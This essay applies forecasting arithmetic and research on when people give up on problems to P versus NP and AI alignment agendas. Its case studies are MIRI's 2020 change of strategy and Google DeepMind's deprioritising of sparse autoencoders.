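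In Gasarch's 2019 poll on P versus NP, the people he counted as experts were less likely than everyone else to expect a solution before 2100 (55% compared with 69%). These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every expert had thought a solution by then was 55% likely, all of them could have answered "before 2100", and the share would have been 100%.

### Two experts with the same evidence

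Complexity theorists got their most relevant new evidence in decades on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP and OpenAI released another the same day. Theorists had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. Under the conjecture, no method that only adds and multiplies can find the permanent as quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as a traditional warm-up for proving P ≠ NP.

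Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Gasarch, that the result was the field's most important of the year so far. So he and Scott Aaronson both knew about it when they wrote about P versus NP over the next ten days.

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote on 25 November that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. The night before, he had read a new OpenAI proof that any method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers needs at least about n^2.25 steps. He had never expected proving any such limit above n² to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, which is also a claim about what no method can do.

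On 3 December Fortnow repeated in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to see P ≠ NP proved in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he thinks nobody has a good approach. He compares setting AI models to work on it to cavemen working together to reach the moon. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, except for P versus NP, which he thinks needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

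They agree about what has been proved but differ over whether the new limits are steps towards P ≠ NP or results about easier problems that happen to look similar. Nobody can be sure which until there is a proof. Neither gave odds. Someone who can't choose between their views could assign each a hazard rate, say 20% and 1% a year, and start with equal belief in each. Five years without a proof would cut the weight on the higher rate from 50% to 26%, and an outsider could make that revision without any sense of how close a proof is.

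### Counting effort instead of years

AI has made forecasts in calendar years much less reliable. One example is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch describes his forecasts of when it would be proved. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he correctly expected one by 2026. But in January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October that year, one of 372 results that day, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

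Gasarch's last forecast may have been reasonable for human mathematicians working at their usual pace. A commenter on Fortnow's December post argued that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months or days, so being confident that it won't settle P versus NP is like being confident that people wouldn't have settled it in hundreds of years.

The gamma formula still works if t and s measure effort. Let one unit be a year's work at the old pace. If AI multiplies the pace by k, the next s calendar years count as k × s units. With a = 1 and b = 5, and 15 units already spent without a solution, the forecasts for the next five calendar years are:

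| Pace of work | Units of effort in 5 years | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 20% |
| Twice as fast | 10 | 33% |
| Ten times as fast | 50 | 71% |

The chance rises more slowly than the pace because a problem that resists the extra effort is probably a hard one.

Estimating k is difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a small pilot in which people tried to speed up a training script using one of two AI models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the older model's users achieved in eight, so an hour with the newer model was equivalent to about 1.8 hours with the older one on that task.

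METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and that including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

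That estimate is about how fast models improve, not how much alignment research gets done. A forecaster who applied the formula to an alignment agenda with k = 2 would be assuming that AI had helped its researchers as much as it had helped Anthropic's model developers.

### Work that can't be checked quickly

They may not have gained as much, because AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. A proof checker can reject a thousand faulty proofs without using a mathematician's time, so developers can train models on the results and run many attempts in parallel. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that this kind of training is harder to use on tasks where success is hard to define exactly or takes a long time to determine. Deciding which line of research to start next is one such task.

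The article describes *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) that included tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The slow parts of the work limit how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose half of an agenda's working time goes on experiments that a computer can score and half on judging what the results mean. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster but leaves the judging unchanged, the whole agenda goes only 1.8 times faster. In the table's example, the five-year chance of a solution would be 31% instead of 71%. Even if the experiments took no time at all, the agenda would go only twice as fast.

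Effort also counts only if it goes towards the missing part of the solution. Many copies of one AI model may try much the same ideas, so a forecaster who counted each copy as a separate researcher could overestimate how thoroughly the copies had searched.

Cotton-Barratt's update from failure applies only if people would have recognised success. Mathematicians usually would, and they can say with confidence that nobody has proved P ≠ NP. But alignment researchers may not recognise a working method, so they can't be sure which of their years of effort to count as failures.

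### Comparable to what?

All of these forecasts depend on a reference class, the set of problems that the forecaster treats as comparable. Choosing the class is the weakest part of the method, because a problem belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ greatly.

P versus NP is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, chosen in 2000. Six were still open at the start of 2026, and AI systems helped to settle at least two of them that year, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) says he heard about the proof the morning after a dinner guest asked him if it was still several years away. A forecaster who used the Millennium problems in 2026 as the reference class would give P versus NP about a one in three chance of being solved in the next year. Using Hisano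 and Sornette's conjectures instead would give 1%. That class is larger, but it comes almost entirely from before capable AI existed. The Millennium class is recent, but it has only six members, and the forecaster has picked it after seeing how well the year went.

Forecasts can also differ after long waits even without AI. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) asks whether a problem that has been open for 100 years will stay open for 50 more. A rule based only on the problem's age gives a 67% chance that it will (the gamma formula with a = 1 and b = 0), while a constant rate of 2% a year gives 36%. The post treats this as a serious conflict and attributes the 36% figure to Hisano and Sornette. But their best estimate was 1% a year, which gives about 60%, so most of the conflict comes from which of the study's rates the forecaster uses.

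For alignment, the range is wider still. Roger Dearnaley thought the field had received about 10,000 person-years of work. Using his totals for steam engines and rocketry as ceilings in the log-uniform formula gives the chance that another 10,000 would be enough:

| Ceiling on the work needed | Chance that doubling the effort succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30,000 person-years (steam engines) | 63% |
| 3.5 million person-years (rocketry) | 12% |

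A forecaster can't use the formula to choose between these rows. The choice depends on whether they think alignment is more like steam engines or rocketry, which is what researchers were already disagreeing about. Both examples are also successes. A fairer reference class would include technologies that people tried for decades to build and never did.

Mathematical conjectures are an awkward comparison for alignment because they have exact statements and a single proof settles them for good. A theory that guarantees good behaviour might resemble a conjecture, but a method for aligning the next generation of models has to work on systems that don't exist yet. If alignment instead takes a series of fixes, there is no final date to forecast.

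Some people would reject such estimates altogether. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, written years before he changed his mind about P ≠ NP, Aaronson agreed with the physicist David Deutsch that people can't make even decent probabilistic predictions about events that depend on new knowledge. Cotton-Barratt answers that people have to decide what to work on anyway, and their decisions already involve a judgment about the odds. For example, a funder who turns down an agenda because it is too far from working has made an implicit forecast.

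A better reference class for an alignment agenda would be other research agendas, recorded with their starting dates, the effort spent on them and their outcomes. The record would have to include agendas that people quietly dropped, and its compilers would have to define maturity before looking up the outcomes. Until such a record exists, forecasters can run the calculation with several classes and see whether their decision changes. A funder who would support an agenda at either 12% or 63% doesn't need to decide which class fits best.

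## Deciding when to abandon an approach

The longer an approach goes without success, the stronger the case for trying something else. On an incremental problem, finished steps help a researcher judge when to move on. Researchers have much less evidence on an insight problem, because an approach that will never work can feel the same as one that will work tomorrow. Andrew Wiles, for example, dropped an approach three years before he found the idea that made it work.

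Impasses that people escape may feel somewhat different from those they don't. In four experiments with 856 people, *Impasse-driven problem solving* (Ross and Arfini, 2024) found that the two differed in how fast people's thinking seemed and how positive they felt, but not in motivation. A researcher could use this difference only if it appears during the impasse, not just in how people remember it afterwards.

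Researchers can also pause work on an approach, with some idea of what would make them resume, or split their time between it and another approach. If the original approach would have worked, abandoning it may lose the solution altogether, while pausing or splitting time only delays it.

### How people give up

Psychologists once thought that people work on a problem until they are confident enough of an answer. Ackerman points out in *It's Time to Opt Out* (2026) that anyone who followed this rule would work forever on a problem they couldn't solve. In her "diminishing criterion model" from 2014, people instead have a time limit and demand less confidence as time passes, so after a minute they accept an answer they would have rejected after ten seconds.

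In the 2014 experiments, some people could answer "I don't know", but they probably didn't do so often enough. On three-word riddles like the one whose answer was "horse", they said "I don't know" about 25% of the time, and only 55% of their other answers were right. On trick questions that suggest a wrong answer, they said it only 7% of the time and got about 35% right. They gave up less often on the trick questions even though they got more of them wrong.

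The 2026 paper adds a third rule, under which people quit when their confidence falls below a certain level. In three experiments, 596 people answered verbal analogies or general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Most of them could then choose whether to submit it. In the first experiment, people gained two points for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, so submitting an answer raised their score on average only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. In the groups with a choice, average confidence in the answers people held back was between 30% and 39%, and about the same share of those answers were right, so people were mostly correct to hold them back.

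Ackerman found that, on average, the level at which people quit did not depend on how long they had been working. She had considered that they might become reluctant to waste the time they had already spent. Individuals varied a lot, partly because many held back only a few answers, so some people may grow more stubborn with time and others less.

A fixed confidence threshold is a good rule if confidence reflects the chance of success, as it did on these questions. On insight problems, warmth often stays low until just before the answer, so a person who quit whenever it was low would abandon some problems they were about to solve. Ackerman's participants were also judging an answer they already had, which a researcher at an impasse lacks.

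People consider how likely a problem is to be solvable when they know the odds. Payne and Duggan (2011), in *Giving up problem solving*, accurately told participants how likely a water-jar problem was to be solvable. Participants spent longer on unsolvable problems when the odds were better and when the problem had more possible states to explore. Nobody can give alignment researchers such odds, so they have to estimate their own.

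Work already done can also distort the decision. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people whether they would invest in imaginary projects by doing a hard sum. Each project had a stated chance of success, which didn't depend on getting the sum right. Some projects then required a second sum, and people agreed to it more often than to a similar sum for a new project. This is a sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of the effort they have already put in. However, people faced the second decision only if they had agreed to the first sum, so they were probably in the mood to work, which may explain some of the difference.

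Earlier studies of sunk costs in mental effort gave inconsistent results, but time already spent does seem to influence people's choices. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, asked 821 Americans to choose between hypothetical projects. People were more likely to choose a project if they had already spent time on it. The original study had found this effect for money but not for time.

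Ackerman's participants may have avoided the sunk-cost effect because they lost at most a minute by quitting a question and always had another to try. A researcher who leaves an agenda after five years has much more to lose. Those five years may also have made a solution more likely in the next year, which is a good reason to stay. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether a researcher is staying for that reason or because of the sunk-cost effect.

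### What another unit of effort is worth

Suppose a researcher thinks an approach has a 20% chance of never working. If it does work, it will need between 1 and 1,000 units of effort, with equal weight on every doubling (the log-uniform prior). After z units without success, the chance that it is a dead end is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − ln z/ln 1,000))

| Units spent without success | Chance that it is a dead end | Chance that the next unit succeeds |
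|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 43% | 0.25% |
| 500 | 71% | 0.08% |

After 100 units of effort, the approach is still more likely than not to work eventually, but the next unit has only a 0.25% chance of success. Most of the decline would occur even if the researcher were certain that the approach would work. The chance for the next unit would then fall from 10% to 0.4%, because the solution could be anywhere in the remaining 900 units.

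A researcher can be right to leave an approach that would probably work. If a solution is worth 100 units of effort, the next unit is worthwhile only while it has more than a 1% chance of producing the solution. That chance falls to 1% after about 17 units, when the approach still has a 70% chance of eventually working.

A solution to alignment might be valuable enough to justify pursuing one approach for a long time if there were nothing else to try. There are usually other approaches, so researchers should compare what the next unit of effort would achieve on this one with what it would achieve on another.

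### Dividing time between two approaches

Suppose approaches A and B would be equally valuable if they worked, switching between them takes no time or effort, and failure on one is no evidence about the other. The hazard rate of success is 1/(5 + t) after t years of work on A and 0.5/(5 + s) after s years on B. These rates start at 20% and 10% a year.

A "greedy" rule is to work on whichever approach has the higher rate now. The researcher starts with A, whose rate falls to 10% after five years, the same as B's. After t years on A and s years on B, the rates are equal if 5 + t = 2(5 + s), so the researcher then keeps them equal by spending two years in every three on A. For example, after nine years on A and two on B, both rates are 1/14, or about 7% a year.

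No other schedule gives a better chance of success by any given date. Because each approach is most promising in its first year and gets steadily less promising after that, taking the highest rate available never means missing a better year that comes after a worse one.

The exact split matters surprisingly little, though. Over 20 years, the chances are:

| Plan | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
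| Greedy rule (15 years on A, 5 on B) | 82% |
| All 20 years on A | 80% |
| 10 years on each | 81% |
| All 20 years on B | 55% |

Switching takes time in practice, which could easily cancel the greedy rule's small advantage over staying with A. Splitting helps far more when the researcher can't tell which approach is A. Choosing one at random and staying with it gives a 68% chance, while dividing the time equally gives 81%.

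People can divide their time between tasks fairly well when they get regular results. In *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007) asked people to make as many words as they could from two sets of letters and let them switch sets whenever they liked. People switched often and spent more time on the set that yielded more words, although they waited longer after their last word before leaving the poorer set. Each new word gave them evidence of how productive a set was, which researchers waiting for a single insight don't get.

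The greedy rule fails when an approach needs groundwork first. Suppose approach C can't succeed in its first three years but has a hazard rate of 0.3 a year after that. Someone using the greedy rule would never start C, because its rate in the first year is zero. But over ten years C has an 88% chance of success, compared with 68% for the best split between A and B. With only four years left, A is the better choice, because it has a 44% chance of success and C has 26%.

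To choose well between A and C, a researcher has to compare their rates over the whole period, not just the next year. That requires knowing that the groundwork is there. In the tipping model of insight, a solver can get closer while every attempt still fails, so after three years, researchers working on C may have the same record of failure as researchers at a dead end.

### Why three teams changed course

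In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, announced that it was moving away from the research its leaders had been most excited about. The project, begun in 2017 and mostly unpublished, was a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. A year earlier MIRI had felt it was making "steady progress", though the concrete results were disappointing.

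Part of Soares's reason was a sense that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. He didn't point to a test that the project had failed. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gives the reason as less concrete progress than expected. A missed expectation is better evidence than a feeling of being stuck, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the research or the original forecast.

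MIRI had no better alternative ready either, and its leaders were still pessimistic about most other proposals in the field. Soares argued that, given a deadline, it is better to give up slow work for projects with a real chance. That is right only if such projects exist or a search has a reasonable chance of finding one. MIRI's search took "several years of reorienting and exploring different options", according to its 2024 strategy update.

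Soares also wasn't sure whether the fault lay in the project's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory. If the execution was at fault, a better attempt might succeed. MIRI let some staff try to rescue the research while others left or explored new ideas, which was sensible given this uncertainty.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could cite a failed test. It had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity using a few features at a time from a large learned set. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people understand. Nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the features against, so the team looked for a practical task on which sparse autoencoders should help.

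The team chose to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways that did not appear in the detector's training data. They expected a detector that used only a few features to do better on unfamiliar requests. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that it did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity. The probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar requests. A detector with one feature couldn't learn even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could learn them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of request.

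This result alone did not persuade the team to change direction, since the method might suit other tasks better. But several other tests had also gone badly, and Smith and colleagues argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. The tests were not fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which reported one of them, shared two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, with the DeepMind study.

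*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for sparse autoencoders "initially tricked" the researchers. The researchers wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform other methods, but the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong method to compare against.

The DeepMind team gave its research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon it. Smith and colleagues said they might return to the method if researchers made significant progress on its core problems. They also said it is extremely hard to tell fixable flaws from fundamental ones. The team later published a new set of sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use, described in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

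*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reviews earlier work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress partly by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good they had to be for the method to be useful. The team now thinks it would have learned more, and sooner, from practical tasks.

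Even a practical test is of little use if researchers can't tell what its failure means. Starting in late 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor, based on their theory of natural latents, that would let people make changes such as moving one person's head. They chose the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping it would work or at least give them useful feedback. The editor worked badly and they learned very little, so they now consider the project a major mistake.

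Suppose a crude attempt like this had a 10% chance of working if the theory was ready for practical use and a 2% chance if it wasn't. Someone who had been 50% sure that the theory was ready should still be 48% sure after the attempt failed. If the chances were 70% and 20%, the same failure would lower their confidence to 27%. Wentworth and Lorell gave up the editor but kept the theory, and by the end of 2024 they were working on another project with an image generator. The failure was only weak evidence against the theory, so they had no strong reason to drop it.

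### Degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested judging an approach by its record. In 1970 he argued that scientists work in research programmes, each with a core of ideas they protect and surrounding assumptions they are willing to change. He called a programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away awkward results after the results appear.

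By this standard, sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. Researchers predicted that they would make detectors more robust, and this was mostly wrong. But the DeepMind team credits them with unexpected discoveries, including that models internally represent which people and things they can recall facts about.

Lakatos's critics, especially Paul Feyerabend, replied that a degenerating programme can recover. Scientists therefore can't use the rule to decide when to quit unless they add a time limit, and any limit is arbitrary. Lakatos himself discussed the example of William Prout, a chemist who proposed in 1815 that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so every atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5 times hydrogen's. For about a century, attempts to explain the discrepancy could easily have looked like excuses. Then scientists discovered that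 chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37.

Lakatos accepted that someone could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they were honest about its record. He thought journals and funders could still refuse to support it. This weakens his rule as advice to a researcher, but a funder can use it to decide how much money to give an approach without predicting whether the approach will recover.

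### Setting limits before the work begins

Researchers can limit the effect of sunk costs by deciding before they start how long to try an approach. The Google DeepMind team aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. When the time is up, the researchers look for an objective task on which their findings make a difference, ideally with help from someone outside the project. The team recommends extending the period at most once.

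Two weeks is reasonable when experiments are quick, but some good projects would fail this test. The DeepMind team describes one, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before finding a pattern in a model's activity that seemed to represent its character as an assistant. It accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had tried to set a task from the start. It thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because they have early access to new models, where there is more to discover, and excellent taste, though many other researchers would probably like to think their own taste justifies the same exception.

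A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton and Darwin could hardly have done so before they had their theories. This is a good argument against requiring early proof of usefulness, but researchers can set other criteria. A team that expects to need three years of groundwork can write down what should exist after each year, such as a proof of a special case or a correct prediction. If the first year's result is missing, the team has learned something about its approach, even though it never expected a solution that year.

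Outside reviewers have not put years into the project, so sunk costs should affect them less. But they may overlook groundwork, and they may disagree with each other, as the safety researchers in the *TASTE* study often did. They will probably find it easier to judge whether a project has met its written criteria than whether it is promising. MIRI kept most of its research private, which would have made either kind of review harder.

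Breaks might help too, although the evidence from these cases is thin. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to quieter places and changed how they worked. MIRI reported shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, the biggest being the move away from its 2017 project. The new surroundings may have helped the researchers see that the project was failing, or just made it easier to abandon. Researchers who pause an approach should write down what would make them resume it, as Smith and colleagues did, because otherwise they may not notice when the reason for pausing no longer applies.

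A field can reasonably keep an approach going after most of its researchers have good reason to leave. In the example of A and B, one researcher works on A for five years before starting B. Ten equally productive researchers would do that much work on A in six months, so some of them should move to B almost immediately.

In 2020 MIRI considered becoming a home for several different approaches because it had become less sure which was best. Google DeepMind similarly describes trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely as "one bet among several". Its team argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, but doesn't want everyone to stop working on it.

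If every team leaves an approach after the same disappointing result, it can go from having too many researchers to having none, without anyone intending it. Funders can prevent this by paying a few people to continue. If a later discovery removes the main obstacle, as the discovery of chlorine's isotopes did for Prout's hypothesis, someone will still know how to use it.
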